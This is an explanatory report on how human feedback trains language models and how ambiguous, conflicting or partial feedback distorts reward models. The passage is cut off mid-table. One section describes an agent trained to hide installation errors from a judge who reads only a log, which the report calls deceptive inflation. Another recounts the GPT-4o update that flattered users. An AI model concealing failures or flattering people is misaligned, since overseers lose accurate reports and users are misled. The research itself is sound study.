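# Training language models on ambiguous or unstructured human feedback

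## How feedback trains a language model, and how feedback can be unclear

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its first and longest training, mostly on text from the web, teaches it only to continue a passage. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a model at this stage is given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web pages. Developers therefore train the model further to answer requests the way people want. Much of this training relies on human feedback: answers that people write, choices they make between answers, ratings they give, and messages they send when an answer falls short.

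A training program can use human feedback only after someone has turned it into a number or a target text. This step is simple to carry out, but it is easy to get wrong because the person's meaning may be uncertain. Feedback is ambiguous when the person could have wanted any of several different changes. It is unstructured when it arrives as free text or behaviour, without a rating, ranking or example answer. A complaint typed into a chat window is often both ambiguous and unstructured.

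The following exchange is a running example. A user pastes in a lease and asks for a summary for a tenant. The model returns a full-page summary that gives the notice period as one month. The user replies that the summary is too long, that the notice period is two months, not one, and that they also need a cover email.

### From example answers to a trained model

Most later work builds on a recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out for OpenAI's InstructGPT model. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A team of about 40 contractors, known as labelers, wrote example answers to prompts, the texts that users submit, and training on about 13,000 prompts taught the model to reproduce such answers. For a prompt x and an example answer y, SFT minimises

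$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the model, θ its adjustable parameters, and y<sub>t</sub> the answer's t-th token. The model pays a penalty whenever it gives a low probability to the token that the labeler actually wrote. As Lambert notes, the first round of training uses the same loss; the difference is that developers now leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and does not learn to write users' questions.

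The formula has no term for doubt about the example. If a labeler takes "a tenant" to mean someone about to sign a lease, and writes 400 words on deposits and repairs, SFT moves the model towards those 400 words, even if the user meant someone about to move out.

Good answers are slow to write, and people can usually pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write one. In the next stage, labelers therefore ranked the model's answers, between four and nine for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields between six pairs (for four answers) and 36 (for nine). Developers fit a reward model to these pairs. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single score, r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x.

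The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten points to both answers changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs of a chosen answer y<sub>c</sub> and a rejected answer y<sub>r</sub>,

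$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Training barely changes the scores when the chosen answer already scores two points above the rejected one (a loss of 0.13), but it corrects them strongly when the chosen answer scores two points below (a loss of 2.13).

Much of the information in a labeler's judgment is lost before it reaches this formula. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative, so both summaries in a pair may give the wrong notice period. The strength of the preference tends to be lost too. Some early projects let labelers mark their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each mark to a win or loss before training.

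In the last stage the language model, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, writes answers to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each whole answer, and an algorithm shifts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

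The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates people's judgement, and its scores become unreliable for text unlike the text it was fitted on. No labeler looks at the answers during this stage. If the reward model gives high scores to a feature that was not the labeler's reason for preferring an answer, training pushes the policy towards that feature. Collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

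*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips the separate reward model. In the Bradley–Terry loss, DPO replaces the reward model's scores with the policy's own log-probabilities, measured against the SFT model's. This makes the engineering much simpler, but DPO uses the labels in exactly the same way as reward-model training does.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes 2026 recipes with many rounds of training, in which developers train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one. A large share of the effort goes into tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Stronger models now write most of the example answers for SFT. Academic studies find that comparison labels from AI systems perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still guard their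 human preference data as a competitive advantage. In the lease example, a program could check the notice period against the lease, but human judgement is hard to replace for "too long" because there is nothing to check it against.

### The forms feedback takes

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) separates instructive feedback, which tells a system what to do, from evaluative feedback, which tells it how well it is doing. Example answers and edits are instructive, while comparisons, ratings and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes are evaluative. Written comments can be either or both. In the lease reply, a single sentence contains both "too long", which is evaluative, and "two months, not one", which is instructive.

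| Form | In the lease case | What the trainer still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Example answer | Someone writes the summary they would have wanted | Which of its features matter |
| Comparison or ranking | A half-page summary beats the full page | Why it won, and by how much |
| Thumbs or rating | Thumbs-down on the full page | What was wrong, and what would have been better |
| Edit | The user changes "one month" to "two months" and deletes three paragraphs | Whether other readers need those paragraphs |
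| Free text | "Too long", typed in a comment box | How much to cut, and from where |
| Follow-up message | The reply with its complaint, correction and request | Which parts are feedback at all |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) counts learning from corrections, natural language and implicit signals as RLHF, alongside learning from comparisons and ratings. In practice, comparisons are so dominant that many people use "RLHF" to mean learning from pairs. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes comparisons as a very limited way for people to give feedback and argues for a wider range.

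Supply is another reason to look beyond buttons. Only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to figures that *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) takes from earlier work. Follow-up messages are far more plentiful. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs and found feedback in 77 of them, 101 cases in all. They sorted the cases into five types, which later studies have taken over:

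- Rephrasing (37 cases): the user puts the request again in other words. "I meant a short list of what the tenant has to do."
- Asking for missing information (24): the user wants something the answer should have contained. "And what about the deposit?"
- Pointing out an error with a correction (18): "No, the notice period is two months."
- Pointing out an error without a correction (13): "The notice period is wrong."
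- Praise (9): "Great, thanks."

In the scheme, the type with 24 cases is called "Ask for Clarification", and the user is the one asking. In this report, a clarifying question is one the model asks to learn which of several intents the user has.

Some of these types are more useful for training than others. A correction gives part of the right answer, while a bare "that's wrong" only marks the old answer as bad. If a user rephrases a request and the second answer is better, a trainer can use the two answers as a comparison, with the second preferred. Praise is clear but scarce. Identifying the type also takes judgement. A second annotator reread part of the sample and agreed fairly well with the first on which messages contained feedback (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Where both saw feedback, they chose the same type 79% of the time.

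Some real messages also combine several types of feedback, or combine feedback with a new request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 443 user turns with the same scheme and found only five that fell under more than one type. This count may understate how common mixed messages are, because it covers only mixtures of one feedback type with another. A correction followed by a new task gets a single label, so the lease reply would probably not have been among the five. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, start from the problem that one message may combine corrections, preferences and new requests, each of which supports a different change in the model or none.

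### Five sources of unclear feedback

Engineers tend to file every puzzling label under "noise". At least five different things can lie behind one, and they need different remedies.

A request can itself be ambiguous. "A summary for a tenant" doesn't specify whether the tenant is about to sign or about to leave, or whether they want the main points or every duty. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to infer the user's intent and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. The labelers therefore left the least clear requests out of the training data and relied on their own guesses about the user's intent for the rest. The researchers acknowledge that these guesses may differ from what the user intended, since the labelers had not written the prompts.

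A user's reaction can be ambiguous even when their request was clear. A user who calls a page "too long" might mean that it has too many clauses, that its sentences ramble, or that they want to read it on a phone. Hiring more labelers to reread the message produces more guesses, but only the user knows which is right.

People can disagree even when each of them gives clear feedback. For example, a tenant may want a five-line answer while a housing adviser wants every clause covered. Pooling their labels produces a single score that may suit neither. The judge's identity is then hidden context, meaning information that affects the judgement but isn't given to the reward model.

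Careless labels come from people who would have answered differently with more time or interest. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists fading attention, time pressure and payment per example, which rewards speed over care, as causes. Collecting several labels for each example helps as long as the mistakes are independent, but often they are not, since hurried labelers may all favour the answer that looks tidier. Lindner and El-Assady criticise most methods in the field for assuming that people err at random and are otherwise unbiased.

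Careful labelers can all agree and still be wrong when they can't see the evidence that matters. A labeler who receives two summaries without the lease cannot know that "one month" is an error, and will reasonably pick whichever summary reads better. Casper and colleagues describe a robotics case in which people judged a simulated hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to be grasping the object, because the judges could not tell the difference. Showing the labeler the lease would solve the problem in the first example, but people can also miss errors when they have the evidence in front of them. In one study that Casper and colleagues cite, people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

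The finished dataset rarely shows what made the feedback unclear. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their disagreements could come from haste, differences in taste, or prompts that two people read in two ways, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish these causes. Even high agreement wouldn't rule out unclear feedback, because labelers who all lack a relevant fact can agree completely.

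### Asking about the request and asking about the feedback

Asking the user is a natural remedy for two of these sources, the ambiguous request and the ambiguous reaction. But asking what a request meant is different from asking what feedback meant, and we can learn little about one from research on the other.

Before writing the summary, the model could ask, "Is the tenant about to sign, or thinking of leaving?" The answer changes what the model writes next. After the user complains that the summary is too long, it could ask, "Should I drop some clauses, or keep them all and say less about each?" That answer explains a judgement the user has already made, so it affects how a trainer should label the first summary as well as what goes in the next draft. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. For example, a user who has explained that the tenant is about to sign can still find the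 page too long and not say why.

Unclear requests and unclear feedback also differ in who can answer questions about them. Only the user knows what they wanted from a request. Questions about feedback can go to whoever gave it. In a labeling project, that is a paid labeler, who can explain a choice hours later without keeping a user waiting. Either kind of question takes somebody's time, so whether to ask depends on the value of information, which is how much learning the answer before acting is expected to improve the outcome.

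A user who asks for a shorter summary has little reason to think about whether summaries should be shorter for everyone or only for them, but a trainer may need to know. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The correction is clear, but it would be a mistake to make all pasta recipes vegan because of it. They had a language model decide which complaints and corrections from real conversations should apply to every future user with the same question, and it accepted 47.9%. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of those verdicts, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that about half of such feedback should not change a model's default behaviour.

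### What to learn from the lease reply

The notice period is the easiest part of the reply to check, because the lease states it. If the lease sets two months, every acceptable summary must say two months, whoever is asking. The trainer should still check the lease, since some leases set different periods for landlord and tenant, and the user may have read the wrong line. The model also needs to learn to read notice clauses correctly. If it learned only that notice periods are two months, it would misreport any lease with a different period.

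The lease does not determine whether the summary is "too long". The word "summary" implies some brevity, but the user set no limit. Li and colleagues suggest asking whether every fully valid answer to the original request would have to meet the demand. If so, the demand belongs in the model's default behaviour; if not, it is a refinement for particular circumstances. Their own example also mixes a factual correction, a length limit and an unrelated request, and its length limit passes the test. Here the demand for a shorter summary could pass or fail. The cautious reading is only that this user wanted less than a page, and any wider lesson should wait until other users' reactions support it.

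The cover email is a new task. The model should write it, but the trainer should not penalize the summary for lacking one, because the user had not yet asked for it.

Suppose the trainer skips this sorting and makes an ordinary comparison, with the first page as the rejected answer and the revised reply as the chosen one. The revised reply is shorter, has the right notice period and comes with an email. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference in total score. A reward model that gives two points for a correct notice period and nothing for the rest therefore assigns the recorded choice a probability of 88%, and so does one that gives two points for any attached email. Both have a loss of 0.13 on this pair. To find out which of the two training has produced, the trainer needs other pairs, in which the reply with the correct notice period is not the one with an email.

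A thumbs-down alone would give the trainer much less information. The 2026 study by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend grades feedback by whether it tells the model how to fix the answer, only what the problem is, or only that the answer is wrong. The user's remark about the notice period belongs to the most informative grade and a thumbs-down to the least. A thumbs-down would apply to the whole page, so the clauses the model got right would receive the same mark as the one it got wrong. It also wouldn't show what to change, because a user who wanted more detail would press the same button as one who wanted less. The trainer wouldn't learn that the user wanted a cover email, although a user annoyed at not having one might press thumbs-down on a faultless summary. A diligent trainer could compare the page with the lease, find the wrong notice period and sensibly guess that it was the reason for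 the thumbs-down, but the user might never have noticed the error.

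## What standard training learns from conflicting labels

The Bradley–Terry model, still the most common objective for reward models according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives each answer a single score even when labelers disagree. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what these scores mean when the data leave out something that affects people's judgements. Ranking answers by score can then give a different order from ranking them by their average benefit to users.

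### The order that fitting produces

In their analysis a judgement depends on two things, the answer a and the hidden context z, and u(a, z) is the value of the answer in that context. The context could be who the labeler is, which instructions they were following, or a random slip of attention. In any given context, people choose the answer with the higher value and toss a coin if the two are equal. Answer a therefore wins the following share of its comparisons with answer b:

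$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big]$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of candidate answers, and each answer scores half a win against itself. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, whose eighteenth-century voting rule gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below that candidate.

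The proof looks at what happens to the loss when the score of one answer changes. Leaving aside a constant factor, the slope of the loss with respect to r(a) is

$$\sum_{c \neq a}\big[\sigma(r(a)-r(c)) - p(a,c)\big]$$

The first term is the share of comparisons with c that the fitted model predicts a will win, and the second is the share a actually wins. At the best fit the slope is zero, so each answer's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. Because all the answers face the same rivals, a higher score always means more predicted wins. An answer with more actual wins must therefore have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

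The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, so correcting one score also changes others. As a result, a fitted model can score an answer below one that every labeler considers worse, which the Borda count never does. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such cases exist for reward models that are linear in fixed features.

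DPO has the same problem because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, it also lacks a theory of whose preferences count.

### A minority with more at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants. Some of its answers explain the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but most of its users come from richer families and would prefer other information. Suppose 80% of users value answer A, which explains the grant, at 0 and answer B, which leaves it out, at 1. The other 20% value A at 10 and B at 0.

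The expected utility of an answer is its average value across users. For A this is 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, and for B it is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so A does more good. But B wins 80% of the comparisons, and the fitted scores must match that share:

$$\sigma\big(r(B)-r(A)\big) = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r(B)-r(A) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

The reward model scores B 1.39 points higher than A. The gap would be the same if the minority valued A at 1,000, because each of them would still choose A just as often. In effect, the Borda count replaces the value a person puts on an answer with that person's ranking of it among the candidates.

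Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the preference for B. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the SFT model's odds of writing B over A by e<sup>gap/β</sup>, where the gap is B's reward minus A's and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. If the SFT model wrote A and B equally often, then with β = 1 the trained model would write B 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds of B would be 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million to one, and the model would almost never tell low-income students about the grant.

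These figures hold if people always choose the answer they value more. If each person instead chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on their own values, members of the majority, who care only a little, pick B 73% of the time, while the minority almost always pick A. B's overall share drops to 58% and the gap to 0.34. With this noise, the data partly reflect how strongly the minority prefer A, but not enough to put A first.

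It would be natural to conclude that fitting follows the majority. In another example from the same paper, it doesn't:

| Answer | Value to users | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 for 60% of users, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Q | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| R | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

P beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons and has the highest average value. Q nevertheless gets the highest fitted score because it beats R 90% of the time. Its score is about 0.15 points above P's, so the reward model predicts that Q will beat P 54% of the time, although it actually does so 40% of the time. Without R in the dataset, P would come first. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers sampled. Halpern and colleagues discuss one form of this problem, in which adding near-duplicate answers to the comparisons can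 change the fitted scores. This is especially likely with language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

Some teams collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many rivals an answer beats head to head. This would put P back in first place, but it would make the result worse in the Pell Grant example, because every remaining label would favour B and the Bradley–Terry loss would keep falling as the gap grew past ln 4.

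Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden context on real reward models. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some labels mark the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The prompts tended to reveal which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer in 52.4% of pairs, one trained only on harmlessness labels in 3.7%, and one trained on both in 25.1%. The model trained on both predicted which ordinary answers people find more helpful almost as well as the helpfulness model did (68.2% against 72.6%), so a developer who checked only this accuracy could easily miss how often it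 prefers harmful answers to jailbreaks. As a remedy, the researchers propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores.

### When averaging works

Under some conditions the fitted order matches expected utility. An answer's value in a particular context can differ from its average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two orders agree if these differences are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer, with a mild condition on that distribution's shape. Tired labelers who misjudge every answer by a random amount fit this description. In the Pell Grant example, the differences don't follow the same distribution, because the value of A differs from its average by +8 or −2 and the value of B by only +0.2 or −0.8. They aren't independent either, because both depend on the same fact about the user.

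When disagreement is only independent noise, collecting more labels solves the problem. If the true gap between two answers is one point, a thousand labels are enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 0.07.

The method can also rank answers correctly when labelers vary in care. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use a model in which all labelers share one reward but differ in how reliably they follow it. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes they are all equally reliable. If half the labelers choose as Bradley–Terry predicts for a one-point reward gap and the other half choose at random, the better answer wins 62% of comparisons, and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.47 but keeps the right sign. The order can reverse only if enough labelers systematically prefer the worse answer.

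There is also a practical case for Bradley–Terry, because reinforcement learning needs a score for text that nobody has compared. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) describes Bradley–Terry as a principled way to get one. The paper compares ways to improve the choice of pairs to label, but keeps Bradley–Terry for the reward model.

The Borda count has some merit even where it departs from expected utility. Halpern and colleagues observe that it favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. Expected utility requires one person's 10 and another's 1 to be on the same scale, which no comparison can establish. It also gives the most weight to whoever feels most strongly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the Pell Grant case, the argument for overruling the majority depends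 on outside knowledge that paying for college matters more than skipping an irrelevant paragraph.

### Why more labels of the same kind don't help

A trainer would like to learn from the labels themselves whether disagreement is harmless noise or a conflict between groups. In general this is impossible. Here are three populations comparing answers A and B:

| Population | How much more users value B than A | Average | Share choosing B |
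|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Two camps, with stronger feelings for B | +3 for half, −1 for half | +1 | 50% |
| Two camps, with stronger feelings for A | +1 for half, −3 for half | −1 | 50% |

The fitted gap is zero in all three cases. The trainer knows B's share to within about five percentage points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000, but more labels can't show which population they came from because the share is 50% in each. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the two divided populations to prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to people who choose with some randomness, as long as the trainer knows nothing about who gave which label.

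InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, the rate we would see if every comparison split 84 to 16. That split could equally arise because all the labelers shared one view and each followed it 84% of the time, in which case averaging is right, or because 16% of them consistently wanted something else.

Collecting more than one judgement from each person helps distinguish indifference from disagreement. If labelers see the same pair on two different days, those who are indifferent will contradict themselves about half the time, while those who belong to a camp will repeat their choice. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences in a population. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result, under different assumptions, that pairwise labels are never enough and that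 people must rank at least three answers. InstructGPT's developers collected such rankings, but the Bradley–Terry loss scores each pair separately and doesn't account for the fact that one person made all of those choices.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility can be lost because of this missing information. In their model, users assign each answer a value between 0 and 1 and choose between answers with Bradley–Terry noise. A number s sets how strongly the choices depend on the values. At s = 10, a user picks an answer that is better by 0.1 about 73% of the time. If each user gives one comparison, then for any training method there is some population in which the best possible policy achieves about s/2 times the average utility of the trained one, which is a factor of five at s = 10. For large s, the worst case for RLHF and DPO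 is at least twice as bad, and it can be far worse when training has to keep the policy close to the SFT model. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy directly on how often its answers beat those of other policies, keeps the worst-case factor to about s/2. Typical losses could be much smaller than these worst cases.

### The incentive to misreport

Because an answer's score depends on its wins against every rival, a labeler can help a favourite by lying about comparisons between other answers. Suppose 100 labelers compare a full-page lease summary, a half-page summary and a refusal to help. Sixty prefer the full page to the half page and 40 prefer the half page, but all of them put the refusal last. The full page wins an average of 80% of its comparisons with the other two answers, and the half page wins 70%. Now suppose the 40 claim to prefer the refusal to the full page.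 The full page drops to 60%, the half page stays at 70%, and the reward model ranks the half page first. The same reversal would happen if only 21 of them lied. They can all still report truthfully which summary they prefer, so checking that comparison would not reveal the lie. The false labels also raise the refusal's score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which voting theorists have long known about. Paid labelers probably have little reason to act on it, since they rarely care what the finished model does. A company, a political campaign or a group of committed users might have good reason to.

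Labelers can also sometimes gain by lying under methods designed for people with different preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this in both of the methods they examined. In one of the two, a single dishonest labeler can, in the worst case, ruin the result almost completely by pretending to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone. They also prove that with k labelers, any strategyproof method, meaning one in which honesty is always the best strategy, can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average utility. They propose a compromise that estimates each labeler's reward separately and takes a median, which under extra assumptions leaves only a small incentive to lie.

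### Example answers that read the request differently

Supervised fine-tuning has a similar problem. Suppose many people write example answers to the request for "a summary for a tenant". Sixty per cent of them assume the tenant is about to sign the lease and 40% that the tenant is about to leave. Let q be the probability that the model writes for a tenant about to sign. The part of the SFT loss that depends on this choice is, on average,

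$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at q = 0.6, so the model learns the proportions in which the writers split. More examples only bring q closer to 0.6.

The answer a user gets depends on how the developer draws answers from the model. If the model samples according to its probabilities, it writes for a signing tenant 60% of the time, regardless of what the user meant. If users divide as the writers did, the sampled answer fits the user's intent 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the model instead gives its most likely answer, it follows the majority reading, which is right for 60% of users and always wrong for the other 40%.

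Asking the user which tenant they meant could resolve the ambiguity for nearly everyone. But if no writer responded with a question, the loss is lowest when the model gives questions a probability of zero. Training on these examples therefore makes the model less likely to ask than it was before, though it might still learn to ask from examples for other prompts.

The SFT model's probabilities preserve the split between labels. Many teams discard that split before training by keeping only the most common label. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) calls this practice conventional and contrasts it with training a model to match the full spread of people's answers. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) treats conflicting answers as a set of valid ones and rewards the model for covering more of them.

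RLHF can remove most of the remaining minority reading. If labelers comparing the two summaries also split 60 to 40, the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the majority reading by 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58, which raises its share of answers from 60% to about 99%. Labelers may also give a lower rating to any answer that asks a question.

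### Judges who see only part of what happened

Sometimes the labelers, rather than the reward model, lack information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a judge who sees only some of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and compares outcomes by their expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats these judgements as if the judge had seen everything. Lang and colleagues show that, when the same events always look the same to the judge, RLHF favours the policy that looks best to the judge, even if another policy is better.

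In one of their examples, an AI agent installs two programs, and the judge reads only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge values an installation nobody attempted at 0, a failure with a visible error at −4, and a hidden failure at −5. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, and so scores the log at −0.5. After a failed installation, hiding the error therefore scores much better than showing it, although the judge would consider it worse if they knew. The visible error would score higher only if the judge thought concealment was more than 80% likely.

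A judge can also be too suspicious. In a second example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, but the agent can produce a long, detailed log that the judge would rather not read. If the judge assumes that no output means the agent skipped the installation, training favours producing the long log. Lang and colleagues call the behaviour in the first example deceptive inflation and the behaviour in the second overjustification. They prove that when RLHF selects a policy that isn't actually the best, and the best policy doesn't look best to the judge, the selected policy must show at least one of these behaviours.

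A trainer who knew what the judge believed could correct for some of this. Write G(s) for the true value of a course of events s, and B(s | o) for the probability that the judge gives it after seeing o. The judge's choices reveal, up to a constant, only the averages

$$\sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

Feedback can't distinguish between two accounts of what the judge values if both give the same averages for everything the judge could see. In the second example, only one account fits the feedback, so modelling the judge's beliefs recovers the true values. It doesn't in the first example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Only an average value for those two cases can be inferred from the judge's choices, so a reward function that gives the agent a high reward for suppressing errors can fit the feedback perfectly.

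Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of these examples with an artificial judge. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while training that took the judge's beliefs into account found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case did not fully determine the judge's values. They also prove that small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values, provided the feedback would determine those values if the beliefs were known exactly. Learning the beliefs at all is harder, because they differ from person to person and nobody has a probability in mind for every possible state of a computer.

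*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a simpler description, in which a judge notices or misses particular features of an output. In one of its theoretical examples, a judge reviews several pieces of code and misses the only security flaw. The feedback then contains no information about how bad the judge thinks security flaws are, so a reward function that favors flaws fits the feedback as well as one that penalizes them. Adding one piece of code with a flaw that the judge does notice solves the problem. If the judge scores sound code at 1 and the visibly flawed code at −4, the flaw lowers the score by five points, and the trainer can subtract five points from the code whose flaw the judge missed. But to make this correction, the trainer must know that the flaw exists and that the judge missed it, so someone else must have checked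 the code. It may then be easier to tell the judge about the flaw and ask for a new score.

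## What happens when models train on raw ratings and follow-up messages

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

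### A reward made from thumbs

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, for example for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

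Besides adding the thumbs signal, the update changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer three points higher. If one new signal gets 15% of the total weight, the candid answer still leads by 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40 points. If both get 15%, the flattering answer leads by 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery. A developer who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong. OpenAI's two accounts give neither the real weights nor results for the update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came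 from that signal.

OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns, so it partly repeated the signal used in training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

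Comparisons by paid raters can also favour flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 sometimes scored sycophantic answers above truthful ones, but that optimising answers for higher scores from this model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

A study at Meta shows more clearly what training on one reaction button does, because only the weight on that reaction changed between versions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of a chat model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

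| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
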